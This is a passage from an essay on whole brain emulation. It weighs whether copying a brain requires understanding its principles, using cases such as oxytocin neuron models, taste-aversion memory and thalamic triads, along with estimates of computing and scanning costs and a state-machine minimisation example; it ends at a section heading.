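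Rossoni, Feng and colleagues (2008), in *Emergent Synchronous Bursting of Oxytocin Neuronal Network*, a paper that Leng co-wrote, propose an answer. Dendrites usually receive signals, but the dendrites of these cells also store oxytocin and can release it. They lie side by side in small bundles, so oxytocin from one cell excites its neighbours. In the model, each cell fires when its voltage crosses a threshold T that changes with time:

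T = T₀ + T_HAP + T_AHP − T_OT

T₀ is constant. T_HAP raises the threshold briefly after each spike, and T_AHP raises it for longer after intense firing. T_OT is the effect of oxytocin from neighbouring dendrites, which lowers the threshold by up to 25 millivolts.

Suckling gradually makes more of the stored oxytocin available for release. A dendrite releases it only when two spikes come within 50 milliseconds of each other, which is rare at the normal firing rate. Eventually a few neighbouring cells with full stores happen to fire quickly at the same time. The oxytocin they release makes nearby cells fire faster and release more, and the burst spreads from bundle to bundle. Then the stores run down, and endocannabinoids, which the cells also release, reduce their input and silence them.

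With 48 neurons in 12 bundles, the model produced bursts of 50 to 70 spikes about every four minutes, close to what happens in rats. It also reproduced the odd results that exciting the cells can stop the bursts, because extra firing drains the stores, and that inhibiting them can start the bursts. Rossoni and colleagues had tuned the model to the timing of spikes and bursts, not to these effects, so reproducing them is good evidence for the model.

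The paper supports most of what Byrnes says about the case. The model drew on about 30 years of data, and its builders knew exactly which behaviour they wanted to reproduce. Someone copying the brain from a connectome alone would have missed the interaction, because it doesn't pass through synapses. But once researchers knew about the interaction, a crude description of the neurons was enough. The model uses point neurons with a few added terms. *Bifurcations of Emergent Bursting in a Neuronal Network* simplifies them further, and they still burst in synchrony. The hard part was discovering that dendrites release oxytocin and that the release matters, which researchers did by measuring the release and blocking its effects.

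Byrnes draws a different lesson. Reproducing the reflex from its cells took decades, but what it does is easy to describe. The cells release a pulse every few minutes when there are signs of suckling. That description would be enough for some purposes, but no one could predict from it that injecting salt solution stops the pulses in rats. Someone has to decide whether the emulation needs to reproduce that effect.

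The mechanism is also less settled than Byrnes's account suggests. Yaguchi, Hagihara and colleagues write in *Dynamic modulation of pulsatile activities of oxytocin neurons in lactating wild-type mice* (2023) that the detailed mechanisms behind the synchronous bursts "remain poorly understood". Popescu, Buraei and colleagues found in *Lactation induces increased IPSC bursting in oxytocinergic neurons* (2019) that bursts of inhibitory synaptic signals to these cells become more common in lactating rats. At least in males, some of these inhibitory bursts begin at the same moment in pairs of cells, so shared synaptic input may help time the synchronous bursts. If it does, the 2008 model matches the outputs partly through the wrong mechanism and would count as a simulation of the reflex.

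### Learning across hours

If a rat tastes something new and falls ill hours later, it will avoid that taste afterwards. In *A molecular mechanism underlying gustatory memory trace for an association*, Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015) gave rats saccharin and made them sick 1 to 20 hours later. The rats learned the aversion at delays of up to 8 hours but not at 20. Aversions from delays of 1 to 3 hours were stronger and took longer to fade than those from 4 to 8 hours, which suggests that the brain keeps two traces of the taste.

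The shorter trace seems to depend on CaMKII, an enzyme that can keep itself switched on. In the insular cortex, which handles taste, levels of the switched-on form rose within half an hour of the new taste and stayed high for about three hours. When Adaikkan and Rosenblum blocked the enzyme 25 minutes after the taste, the rats learned a weaker aversion, even when the sickness came five hours later. Blocking it at four hours made no difference, so something else must maintain the trace by then.

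Byrnes worries about experiments that characterise neurons on the assumption that only the last few seconds matter. If a neuron's response also depends on what happened five hours ago, the data will make no sense. If an input is either on or off in each second, there are 32 possible histories over five seconds and 2¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ over five hours, too many for any experiment to test. A researcher who knows that animals need to connect food with later sickness can tell which few histories to try.

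An experimenter who can measure the state of CaMKII directly, however, doesn't need the history, because the enzyme's state already records the relevant part of it. The experimenter still needs to know which of a neuron's thousands of molecules to measure. Understanding taste learning would help, but so would a broad chemical survey comparing neurons before and after many kinds of experience.

Later work used both kinds of knowledge. Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, gave mice grape Kool-Aid, made them feel ill 30 minutes later, and recorded from individual neurons in the amygdala throughout. They considered three explanations for how the brain links the flavour to the later sickness. The neurons that respond to the flavour might stay active until the sickness, the sickness might reactivate them, or it might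 activate different neurons that join the memory later. The recordings supported reactivation. About a third of the neurons responded to the new flavour and then went quiet, and signals of sickness selectively reactivated them. The more strongly a flavour neuron responded to those signals, the more strongly it responded to the flavour days later.

Something must mark the right neurons during the quiet period. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest a chemical trace that begins with another enzyme, PKA, though they have not shown that this trace marks the neurons. *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety* reports that silencing a certain population of brainstem neurons only while the animal ate also prevented the learning, a further complication that the researchers can't yet explain. The three explanations came from thinking about what the circuit has to accomplish, but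 choosing between them took extensive recording.

### Three-way synapses

The thalamus passes signals from the senses to the cortex. In the part that handles vision, the axon of a retinal cell often contacts two dendrites at once, one on a relay cell, which sends the signal onward, and one on an interneuron, a local inhibitory cell. The interneuron's dendrite then inhibits the relay cell's dendrite close by. Byrnes calls the interneuron's dendrite "backwards" because it sends signals, though it also receives them. This three-way arrangement, called a triad, is very common. *Individual thalamic inhibitory interneurons are functionally specialized toward distinct visual features* (Müllner and Roska, 2024) reports that in one reconstructed piece of mouse thalamus, 94 percent of the retinal contacts on an interneuron also touched a relay cell, and 90 percent of those formed triads.

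Theorists had inferred from this anatomy that each stretch of an interneuron's thin dendrites might work as an independent unit, because signals should fade as they travel along it. One cell could then handle many unrelated channels from the retina. Müllner and Roska tested the idea by tracing the retinal inputs of 12 interneurons and imaging others in living mice. Many of the cells specialised in particular visual features, such as motion, and represented the same feature throughout the cell. An emulation built on the theorists' principle would have modelled those cells incorrectly.

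Modellers have also simulated a circuit without knowing its function. In *Biophysical Network Modelling of the dLGN Circuit*, Heiberg, Hagen and colleagues (2016) called the circuit's role "still poorly understood", but built a detailed model of one interneuron and five relay cells. In the model, inhibition within the triad only adjusted how strongly relay cells responded, while inhibition through the interneuron's axon also shrank the area of the visual scene that drove them. The model is small and only roughly tuned to data from cats, so this is a hypothesis about the real circuit. Still, the researchers described the component first, then simulated it, and got an idea of its purpose from the simulation, which is the order copiers expect.

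### Receptors with slow effects

When a chemical signal reaches an ionotropic receptor, a channel opens and ions immediately flow into or out of the cell, which is easy to model. A metabotropic receptor instead starts a chain of reactions inside the cell. Byrnes points out that this chain can have almost any effect over almost any length of time. It might alter which genes are active, how much of another signal the cell produces, or the rules by which its synapses change. To build a bottom-up model, researchers would have to know the outcome for every type of cell that has such receptors.

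The oxytocin receptor is an example. Maier, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond lactation*, a review, describe how it excites the cell and also sets off reactions that differ between cell types and eventually change gene expression. One of the pathways involved responds to its input x very steeply, roughly as

response = xⁿ / (Kⁿ + xⁿ)

where K is the input that gives half the maximum response and n is 4 or 5. If n were 1, doubling the input from K would raise the response from 50 to 67 percent. With n = 4 it rises to 94 percent, and halving the input cuts it to 6 percent. A modeller whose estimate of the input is off by a factor of two could therefore take a pathway to be nearly off when it is half on. Maier and colleagues infer from other tissues that neurons may behave this way, and nobody has confirmed it in the brain.

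Ruling out metabotropic receptors would not remove the difficulty either. *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting* proposes that a hormone receptor of another class, the prolactin receptor, has immediate effects on a neuron's membrane and lasting effects on its genes, and that the lasting effects make the neuron more sensitive to oxytocin.

This example most clearly calls for more measurement. A modeller might learn from a principle that a particular cascade only keeps the cell healthy, and could then leave it out, but someone has to measure the effects of any cascade that does matter. Understanding could still save a lot of work if most cascades turn out to be irrelevant to the behaviour wanted. Byrnes makes a similar point about neurons that store information in their nuclei. Until a simulation reproduces the right behaviour, its builders have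 a bad model and "no clue how to fix it", whereas someone who knows what the stored information is for can judge what is lost by omitting it.

### Counting components and circuits

Byrnes uses the triad to challenge the common assumption that copying a brain involves less work than understanding it. Let N be the number of different things that copiers must characterise separately, such as types of neuron. Let M be the number of functional components that together carry out the brain's algorithms. Byrnes suspects that N is roughly equal to M, because the brain's building blocks are also very varied. It is natural to imagine instead that N is much smaller than M, with evolution having built many components from a few kinds of building block.

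He also argues that M is at most in the hundreds or perhaps low thousands, because people have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes. Those genes have to specify all the irreducible complexity of the brain's algorithms as well as build the rest of the brain and body.

What is known about N partly supports him. Müllner and Roska put the number of types of output cell in the mouse retina alone at 46. But N depends heavily on what one counts. Many cell types could share the same equations and differ only in their parameters, which a laboratory could measure routinely. The oxytocin neurons needed a standard spiking model with a few extra terms rather than a new theory of the neuron. Unusual components also recur. *Organization of primate amygdalar–thalamic pathways for emotions* reports triads in a different part of the thalamus, where the input comes from the amygdala, so a modeller who had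 worked out the visual triads would have a head start.

The limit on M is weaker than it seems. Genes act in combinations, and 20 genes that can each be on or off have about a million combinations. The genome also contains a lot of DNA that controls when and where genes are active. If the limit holds, it applies to N as well, because the same genes must also build all the strange neurons and receptors. The gene count therefore gives no reason to think there are fewer circuits than components, and at most suggests that both numbers are manageable.

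Even if N and M were equal, the routes would take the same effort only if explaining a circuit took as long as characterising a component. Byrnes's examples may make the principles look easier to find than they usually are. Milk release and taste aversion have obvious purposes, which researchers knew long before they knew the mechanisms. But researchers have described the anatomy of the thalamic interneurons well and still dispute their purpose. If most of the brain is more like the thalamus, explaining the M circuits could take longer than characterising the N components, even if M is small.

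### Running a program without understanding it

Byrnes himself states a simple reply to his argument. Anyone can run an executable file that solves hard factorisation problems, but decompiling it and working out the algorithm would be much harder. Emulating a brain, like copying the old games computer, might require understanding the implementation but not the algorithms.

Byrnes answers that the analogy works because people understand perfectly how processors run executable files. Nobody understands neurons that well, and he doubts that anyone will by studying neurons alone, because neurons may rely on subtle processes that researchers won't measure unless they have a reason to look for them. He thinks understanding the algorithms is the only practical way to make up for gaps in knowledge of the hardware.

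He is right that the analogy assumes the point in dispute, but "perfectly" is too strict a standard. A processor that gets one instruction wrong may crash, while brains work despite constant noise. Koene told Muehlhauser that brains do a lot to keep themselves predictable, such as sending spikes in bursts and using redundant groups of neurons. Brains probably tolerate random errors better than systematic ones. If a modeller gets the rule for one type of neuron wrong, millions of simulated cells will make the same mistake, and redundancy among them won't help.

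To show how hard the brain's hardware is to understand, Byrnes quotes *The Idea of the Brain* on a circuit of about thirty neurons that produces rhythms in the lobster's stomach, though he says he hasn't checked the book's account. Scientists have had the circuit's connectome for decades, along with recordings and extensive computer models, and still can't fully explain how it works. This is a problem for anyone who hoped that a wiring diagram would be enough to copy a brain, as is the trouble researchers have had with the worm *C. elegans*. But the failure to explain thirty neurons is at least as much of a problem for anyone who expects people to explain a human brain before they can copy one.

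A commenter on Byrnes's essay proposed a method that would avoid both kinds of understanding. A mouse laboratory would be filled with cameras and sensors, and an artificial network would be trained to control a digital mouse the way the real brain controls the real mouse. A second network would learn to predict the first one's parameters from brain scans. The digital mouse would be a simulation. Byrnes objected to a similar proposal for people because the result, like the language model trained on a diary, would lack any memory that never surfaced in the recordings.

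### Views among neuroscientists

Neuroscientists working on these problems today disagree in much the same way. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student at MIT who builds AI tools for mapping the brain's wiring, says there is no consensus on what a "good enough" model would be. Some researchers think functional data are enough, and others insist on biophysical accuracy. He adds that nobody yet has a list of all the circuits in the human brain, so any figure for M is a guess.

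Davy Deng, who works in the same laboratory, thinks the failure to emulate the worm from its wiring diagram is a reason to measure more. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and images of the whole animal's activity as it behaves. Ila Fiete, a professor at MIT, sees some promise in recent models that combine a connectome with existing knowledge of a circuit to infer what individual neurons do. She says it will be challenging to do this for the whole brain, because people don't know what most of its circuits do or how they do it.

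## The case that a minimal copy needs the principles, and the combined strategy

A team might build a working copy of a brain without knowing how the brain produces intelligence, but the copy could be enormous. To find the smallest one that still behaves correctly, the team has to decide what to leave out, and that seems to require knowing what the parts are for. The argument goes like this:

1. A brain contains far more structure than it needs to produce the behaviour that people want from an emulation.
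2. Only someone who knows what a piece of structure does for the brain can tell whether the brain could do without it.
3. A copy that leaves out the surplus needs less scanning and less computing power.
4. So understanding shrinks the copy, and nobody can find the smallest copy without knowing the principles.

Hanson's argument about signal processing supports the first step, since it implies that most of a cell's chemistry is housekeeping. The second step is Byrnes's point about neurons that store information in their nuclei. He adds that a modeller who knows what the information is for may find an easier way to get the same effect. The third comes from Sandberg and Bostrom, who observe that as a model becomes more abstract, it needs less computing power, but the understanding it requires "tends to increase radically".

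In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described this as a trade-off between insight and technology. A team with worse scanners and computers can rely less on simulating low-level processes, and needs more theory to write an abstract model instead. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a similar point in an online discussion of the book, KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014). He saw a continuum between inferring useful principles from brains and copying them in detail, and suggested that growing understanding could steadily reduce the computing power an emulation needs. Grace agreed about the continuum, but thought that along much of it a large part of the result would still come from copying well.

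The trade-off supports the fourth step's first claim, that understanding can shrink a copy, but not its second, that only understanding can. A team might also trim a working copy by trial and error. The calculations below show how much a team gains from knowing that a coarser model is enough, however the team finds this out.

### What a coarser model saves in computing

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate the computing power for a human brain by multiplying three numbers: how many things the computer has to update, how many operations each update takes, and how many updates it makes per second. The entries in their table give

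level 6 (chemistry): 10¹⁸ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10²⁵

level 5 (electrophysiology): 10¹⁵ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10²²

level 4 (point neurons): 10¹⁵ × 10 × 10³ = 10¹⁹

They give a total of 10¹⁸ for level 4, which is a tenth of the product of their own entries. This discrepancy is small compared with the other uncertainties.

Learning that level 5 is enough reduces the computation needed by a factor of 1,000 compared with level 6, because the computer no longer has to track 100 chemicals in every compartment and the compartments can be ten times larger. Learning that level 4 is enough reduces it by another factor of 10,000, according to the printed totals. The computer still updates the same number of things, but it does so less often and each update is simpler.

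In 2008 the leading supercomputers were getting ten times faster roughly every 3.7 years. At that rate, covering the seven powers of ten between levels 4 and 6 would have taken about 26 years. The roadmap forecast that a million dollars would buy a supercomputer fast enough for level 4 in 2019 and for level 6 in 2044.

According to the roadmap's figures, a mouse has about 0.1 percent as many synapses as a human, so each estimate falls by a factor of about 1,000. The table also includes a newer estimate for neurons with five compartments each.

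| Model | Human brain, operations per second | Mouse brain, operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Level 6, 2008 estimate | 10²⁵ | 10²² |
| Level 5, 2008 estimate | 10²² | 10¹⁹ |
| Five-compartment neurons, 2025 estimate | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Level 4, 2008 estimate | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁵ |

The published estimates for the mouse disagree. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain would take about 10¹⁴ operations per second and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. Schons, who led that report, wrote in his essay for Asimov Press that it would take 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, 50 to 100 times as many.

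The lower figure, which comes from multiplying about 70 million neurons by 0.3 to 4 million operations each, probably leaves out the synapses. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a forum memo written with help from an AI model, takes the human figure in the table from the 2025 report's more detailed scenario and attributes 98 percent of it to synapses. Scaled down to a mouse, the remaining 2 percent is 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, exactly what 70 million neurons would need at 4 million operations each. So a figure near 10¹⁶ is better for a whole mouse brain.

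That is still about 700 times less than the roadmap's level 5 would need for a mouse, even though both models represent the shape of neurons. The roadmap allowed for about 10,000 compartments per neuron, and the 2025 scenario uses five. Zanichelli and colleagues report a view that two to five are enough in many situations to capture how a neuron's body and dendrites affect each other. If that is right, one finding about dendrites cuts the requirement nearly a thousandfold without leaving out dendritic computation. But they also warn that highly detailed models could need hundreds of compartments per neuron.

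A simulation can also save computing by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it, instead of about 10,000 times a second as an ordinary simulation does. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this event-driven method to cut the computing roughly a hundredfold. It works only if nothing important changes at the synapse between spikes, or if a simple formula can calculate the changes. It is harder to use for neurons with detailed ion channels, because their voltages and currents change continuously.

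In practice, more detailed simulations already require more computing power. Schons estimates that about 20 graphics processors could simulate a whole mouse brain using the simplest model neurons. Researchers used Fugaku, Japan's flagship supercomputer, to simulate the mouse cortex in subcellular detail, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*.

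By the roadmap's estimates, knowing that point neurons are enough, so that level 4 will do instead of level 5, cuts computing by a factor of 10,000 but memory by only a fifth. Half of the memory at level 4 records which neurons each synapse connects. Better theory can't supply that information for a particular person, so an individual emulation has to store it however abstract its neurons are. Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory and the links between processors now hold back large simulations more than raw speed does, so this storage requirement limits what insight can save today.

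### What knowing more saves in scanning

A scanner divides the brain into voxels, which are the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. If V is the volume of the brain, s is the width of a voxel, b is the number of bytes per voxel and c is the number of separate colours or labels that the scanner records, then

data = (V / s³) × b × c

A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres. Imaging it in one colour with 10-nanometre voxels, at two bytes per voxel, would produce 10¹⁸ bytes, or one exabyte, in agreement with Zanichelli and colleagues. Doubling the voxel width to 20 nanometres makes each voxel's volume eight times larger, which cuts the data to 125 petabytes. For a human brain, the same change would reduce their estimate of 2 to 2.8 zettabytes to between 250 and 350 exabytes.

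But knowing the brain's principles may not help much with s. The scan has to be fine enough to follow each axon, and the thinnest are about 50 nanometres across or less. The experts at the 2007 workshop wanted voxels of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, which have about the same volume as a 10-nanometre cube. A newer method, which swells the tissue before imaging it, can trace neurons densely at about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth. That progress came from better chemistry and cell-tracing software.

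The saving would be far larger if a team could do without individual synapses. Voxels one micrometre wide would reduce the data from a mouse scan by a factor of a million, to about a terabyte. The team would then have to generate the wiring from general rules, as Markram planned to, and give up copying an individual mouse.

Understanding helps more with c. Each extra molecular label adds a full set of images, so a scan with 30 labels produces 30 times as much data as a scan with one. If researchers knew that only three of the 30 affected behaviour, using just those three would reduce the data by more than doubling the voxel width would. Schons thinks an accurate model of a neuron might need hundreds of labels.

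There may be a way to reduce the number of labels without that knowledge. The team that developed the tissue-swelling method trained a neural network to predict where certain synaptic proteins are from the shapes of the cells alone, and its predictions were accurate on images it had not seen. Researchers could then stain a small sample for these proteins and infer their locations elsewhere. They wouldn't need to know what the proteins do, but the method would only work for proteins that leave a visible trace in the cell's shape.

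Not knowing what matters also makes it harder to discard data. The images of a human brain would take up about 10²¹ bytes, while *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates the connectomic information in them at a few petabytes, several hundred thousand times less. Zanichelli and colleagues still expect early projects to keep images good enough to show the structures inside cells, because it isn't yet clear which details an emulation needs.

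A team that records too little has a worse problem. Scanning at this resolution destroys the brain, so if the team later finds that it missed an important molecule, it may have no way to go back. To avoid this, a team can record more than it expects to need, which is expensive, or first study other brains to find out what matters. Proposals to combine the two routes differ mainly in how they would find out what matters.

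### Theory, data and partial emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom start from the way computational biologists already work. Experiments produce data and hypotheses, which researchers turn into rough models and then quantitative ones. They run the models, compare the results with real tissue, and use the differences to plan new experiments. The roadmap adds large-scale scanning to this cycle, and large simulations that must both mimic the tissue accurately and test ideas about it.

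The early rounds would use small systems, such as a retina or a cluster of neurons from an invertebrate. Researchers would emulate each one from its own scan and try several levels of detail to see which are good enough. If they found the right level early, the field could concentrate on it. Otherwise it would have to keep working on several at once. Teams would wait until the level was settled before building an automated system that goes from tissue to running model and applying it to larger and larger brains.

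In this plan, researchers use theory to decide what to measure and how to recognise a good result, but they reproduce the behaviour by copying the brain. Some of the tests need very little theory. For example, researchers could train a snail or an insect, scan it, and check whether the emulation still responds as the animal had learned to, without knowing how the animal stored the memory.

The plan is flexible, but it doesn't specify how much theory a team needs before each scan. Sandberg and Bostrom expect trial and error and advances in computational neuroscience to reveal the right level, without saying how much of each is needed.

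### Scanning, explaining and scanning again

Byrnes gives understanding a definite place in the order of work. His preferred route in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* has four steps:

1. Measure a human connectome, with as much additional data as possible.
2. Reverse-engineer how the human brain works.
3. Go back and measure anything essential that the scan turns out to have missed.
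4. Build the emulation.

The route he doubts starts with the same scan but replaces the second step with many measurements of how neurons respond to their inputs. He thinks the scan is the slow, expensive part of either route, so the two camps can work together on it and postpone their disagreement.

Byrnes wants the first scan to include so much because the understanding comes too late to guide it. That understanding helps in the third step, by narrowing what researchers have to look for in the second scan, and again when the emulation runs. One commenter argued that regulations based on computing power would restrict emulation long before they restricted human-level AI. Byrnes replied that this is very true of a copy nobody understands but not obviously true of his kind, because programmers who understood the brain's learning algorithms could rewrite them to run as efficiently as possible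 on the computers they had.

If the goal is to emulate a particular person and the first scan destroys that person's brain, the third step may be impossible. The team could keep some of the tissue, and some imaging methods allow several rounds of staining or leave the sample intact for another microscope, but a molecule that broke down before the first scan would be lost. It would be safer to learn from other donors' brains and scan the person last, once researchers had stopped adding to the list of essential measurements. Byrnes's plan allows this, since its first step requires only a human connectome, and what people learn about brains in general should apply to the person's brain too.

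### One small system at a time

Koene would divide the brain into small systems and model each one separately. Researchers would start with a small piece of tissue and break it into parts small enough to characterise. They would then map the connections between the parts, measure how each part turns its inputs into outputs, and check whether the assembled model does what the whole piece did. Once this worked, they would move on to larger pieces.

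Dividing the problem reduces the number of tests needed. A system with 30 inputs that can each be on or off has about a billion possible input patterns, too many to test. If it consists of ten parts with three inputs each, every part has eight patterns, so 80 tests cover all the parts. Real neurons also respond to the timing of their inputs, so the true numbers are much larger, but dividing still helps.

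The advantage disappears if the parts affect one another in ways that nobody is measuring. The oxytocin neurons, for example, also signal through their dendrites, so a model assembled from their synaptic responses would fail even if the team had measured every response correctly. Koene's method therefore gets its input-output functions by copying, but deciding where to draw the boundaries and which signals cross them requires understanding.

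The method doesn't require the same level of detail everywhere. Koene told Muehlhauser that he expected most of the data to come from one level, with deeper measurements where local processes matter, though he called this strictly a hunch. He doubted that anyone would have to map every protein in a whole brain. Instead, researchers would study the proteins closely in representative samples and learn how to get a model's parameters from things that are easier to measure. He also expected the copying work to show which input-output functions are most common, so that engineers could then save computing by designing efficient processors for them.

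### Measuring everything in small animals

The most developed version is the "detail-first" plan of Zanichelli and colleagues, which responds to the fact that a large brain's wiring is easier to measure than its activity. Researchers can take their time slicing and imaging dead tissue, so a connectome of a large brain is difficult but possible. They have to record activity while the brain is alive and working, and physical limits make it unlikely that anyone will soon record every neuron in a mammal. The best recordings in mice cover about a million of 70 million neurons, while those in larval zebrafish cover about 80 percent of the brain.

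Researchers would therefore begin with the worm, the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish. They would record an animal's neurons, stimulate some of them to see how the others respond, and then map the wiring and important molecules of the same animal. Stimulation matters because many different sets of parameters can produce the same natural activity, so recording alone doesn't show which set is right. With this data, researchers could build models with and without a given detail and find out which details make a difference.

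They would also learn a rule that predicts how a neuron or synapse behaves from what it looks like. If θ stands for the parameters of a model neuron or synapse, a for its anatomy and m for its molecules, the aim is to find a function h such that

θ ≈ h(a, m)

In a small animal, researchers can measure a, m and θ and work out h. In a mouse or a human, they would measure a and m in dead tissue and use h to calculate θ, which they could not measure directly for the whole brain.

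There is some evidence that this can work. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Holler and colleagues, who combined electrical recordings from slices of mouse cortex with electron microscopy and found that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. But that is one parameter in one region, and a whole-brain model needs many. Schons, who is optimistic about emulation in general, calls inferring neural activity from structure "speculative" and is surprised that so few people have explored it.

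This plan relies less on understanding than it might seem to. The function h would be useful even if it were a neural network that nobody could interpret. It describes how parts behave, not what a circuit computes, so it counts as knowledge of details. Testing which details matter doesn't require an explanation either. If the plan succeeds, it will be evidence against the second step of the argument for principles, because researchers will have found out mostly by measuring what they can leave out. Theory would still help them choose which molecules to include in m, since nobody can label every molecule.

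The division between general rules and individual wiring would make later copies cheaper. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* suggests that most differences between people are in their wiring, so working out how neurons respond and change would be closer to a one-time expense for the whole field, and each new emulation would mainly need a new scan. This resembles Koene's distinction between brains in general and Steve, except that the general part consists of measured rules and needn't explain what the hippocampus does.

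### From flies to mammals

Something that a fly can do without may still matter in a mammal, which is a serious objection to deciding what to leave out by studying small animals. For example, Koene told Muehlhauser that he was wary of the worm because its neurons don't generally spike, and because its 302 neurons are so different from one another that he compared them to 302 brain regions. A model of the worm can therefore omit spikes, even though a model of a mouse would need them.

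Koene thought the fruit fly was a much better guide, because it sees, walks on limbs and does other things that mammals do. He asked whether emulating a human differs from emulating a fly in anything besides scale. One reason to think it does is that a fruit fly lives for a couple of months at most, so it can't show whether an emulation needs the processes that preserve a human memory for decades.

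The length of the tests matters as well as the choice of animal. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that neurons' moment-to-moment responses are fairly robust, since people can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak. Changes in neurons over hours and days seem much more sensitive to chemistry. For instance, antidepressants alter how people process emotions, and lack of sleep disrupts memory storage. A model without the relevant chemistry might pass every test lasting a few minutes and then gradually diverge from the original, somewhat like a person on long-term medication. Researchers who relied on short tests would wrongly conclude that the chemistry was unnecessary, even if they were studying the right species.

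Defenders of the combined strategy have a partial reply, since they propose intermediate steps between flies and people. The larval zebrafish is a vertebrate, and the roadmap puts small and then large mammals before humans. Researchers can also check some results directly in mammals, as Holler and colleagues did with synapses in mouse cortex. Findings from small animals would then serve as a first guess about what to include.

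Whether to include a doubtful detail as a precaution depends on how much work it adds. One extra molecular label adds one more set of images to the scan, which a team might accept. Following 100 chemicals in every compartment multiplies the computing by about a hundred, so there is much more reason to find out whether a mammal needs them.

Principles help researchers judge whether a detail they left out of one brain model can also be left out of another. Trial and error can show that a model works without the detail, but researchers need to know why it works to check whether the same reason applies to a different brain. For example, the usual explanation for the worm's lack of spikes is that it is tiny, so a signal can reach the end of a neuron before it fades. Many of a mouse's axons are far too long for that, so a modeller who knew the explanation would include spikes in a mouse model before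 running it.

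## Whether unneeded detail can be found by search instead of understanding

Engineers seem to be able to simplify a machine without knowing what each part is for. They start with a complete description of the machine, merge or remove parts, and keep every change that leaves its behaviour the same. This challenges the argument that a minimal copy of a brain needs the principles, which assumes that only someone who knows what a piece of structure is for can tell whether the brain could do without it. For the same method to work on a brain, the brain must have scale separation, and researchers need a complete enough description to start from.

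### When a coarser model exists

Recall that a system has a detailed state x and a rule f that turns the state and the input I into the next state. A coarse description is a function π that replaces each detailed state with a less detailed one, π(x). For example, π might keep every neuron's voltage and discard the positions of its molecules, so that many detailed states share one coarse description. A coarse model exists if there is a rule F such that, for every state and every input,

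π(f(I, x)) = F(I, π(x))

On the left, the detailed system runs for one step and then π discards the detail, while on the right, π discards the detail before the coarse model runs for one step. The results must agree, so two detailed states with the same coarse description must still share a coarse description one step later, for any input given to both. The output must also depend only on π(x).

A computer meets this condition because its next pattern of bits depends only on the current bits, even though a memory cell storing a 1 might be at 4.8 volts or 5.1 volts. The laser in Sandberg and Bostrom's example nearly meets it if its atoms settle much faster than its light grows or fades, because the strength of the light then practically determines what the atoms are doing. Their turbulent fluid does not meet it if π records the average velocity in each cubic centimetre. Two flows with the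 same averages can have different small eddies, which soon make the averages differ, so no rule F exists for this π.

Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that nobody can make large-scale predictions about a turbulent fluid without simulating all of the small scale. That is a little too strong, since engineers predict the average drag on a wing using rough models of the small eddies. They predict the flow's statistics instead of its exact motion, which amounts to choosing a different π. A species-generic emulation might also be able to keep only the statistics of some details, but an individual emulation has much less room to do so.

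Real systems meet the condition only approximately. Let ε be the largest error that the coarse model introduces in one step, and suppose each step also multiplies any existing error by at most λ. After t steps the total error is at most

ε(1 + λ + λ² + … + λᵗ⁻¹)

If λ is 0.9, the total never exceeds 10ε. If λ is 1.1, the bound passes 100,000ε within 100 steps.

An essay in The New Atlantis made this point without algebra in 2009, after IBM researchers announced a brain simulation that the press called "cat-scale". The simulation ignored nearly everything below the level of the neuron, and the essay criticised IBM for not justifying this. Nobody knew whether a brain would filter out the resulting errors as noise or whether they would add up to large differences in behaviour.

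The condition doesn't refer to what any part is for, so someone with a working detailed model could test it without knowing. They could propose a π, run pairs of states that look the same under it, and see whether they continue to look the same.

### A procedure that needs no insight

Consider a device with one button, one lamp and six internal states, for which someone has written out the full table.

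| State | Lamp | Next state after a press |
|---|---|---|
| A | on | B |
| B | off | C |
| C | off | D |
| D | on | E |
| E | off | F |
| F | off | A |

Computer scientists have a standard way to shrink such a machine:

1. Group the states by output. This gives {A, D} with the lamp on and {B, C, E, F} with it off.
2. Split any group whose members lead to different groups. A press takes B and E to states with the lamp off, but takes C and F to states with it on, so the second group becomes {B, E} and {C, F}.
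3. Repeat until no group splits. Here A and D both lead to {B, E}, B and E both lead to {C, F}, and C and F both lead back to {A, D}, so the procedure stops.

Merging each group into a single state leaves three states, and no smaller machine behaves the same way. The grouping is a π that meets the condition exactly. A person can carry out the procedure without noticing that the lamp lights on every third press. For any finite machine, the same steps find the smallest equivalent, which is unique apart from the names of its states.

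So a minimal copy does not logically require the principles. But the procedure needed the whole table. Someone with only the button and the lamp who started in state A and stopped after two presses would have seen the lamp go off and stay off, and could have wrongly concluded that it would never come back on. More presses would correct that mistake here, but in general no number of presses is enough without a known limit on the number of states. A device with two buttons could act like a simple lamp until somebody entered one particular sequence of 20 presses. There are about a million sequences of that length, and an observer who had tried half of them could easily have missed the special one. With the table, the procedure would find it at once.

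Nobody could write such a table for a brain. If each of the worm's 300 or so neurons could only be on or off, the worm would have about 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A team would instead have to remove parts from a running model and test it on a sample of inputs. This method no longer guarantees finding the smallest model. Search therefore requires less insight but more technology, because it has to start from either a fuller copy or very rich data.

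The result also depends on what counts as output. Suppose one calculator finds 8 × 7 by adding up eight 7s and another looks up the product. If only the final answer counted, removing unneeded detail would reduce both to the same machine. A team that wants its minimal copy to remain an emulation therefore has to preserve some of the brain's internal activity as well.

### Simplifying a neuron by hand

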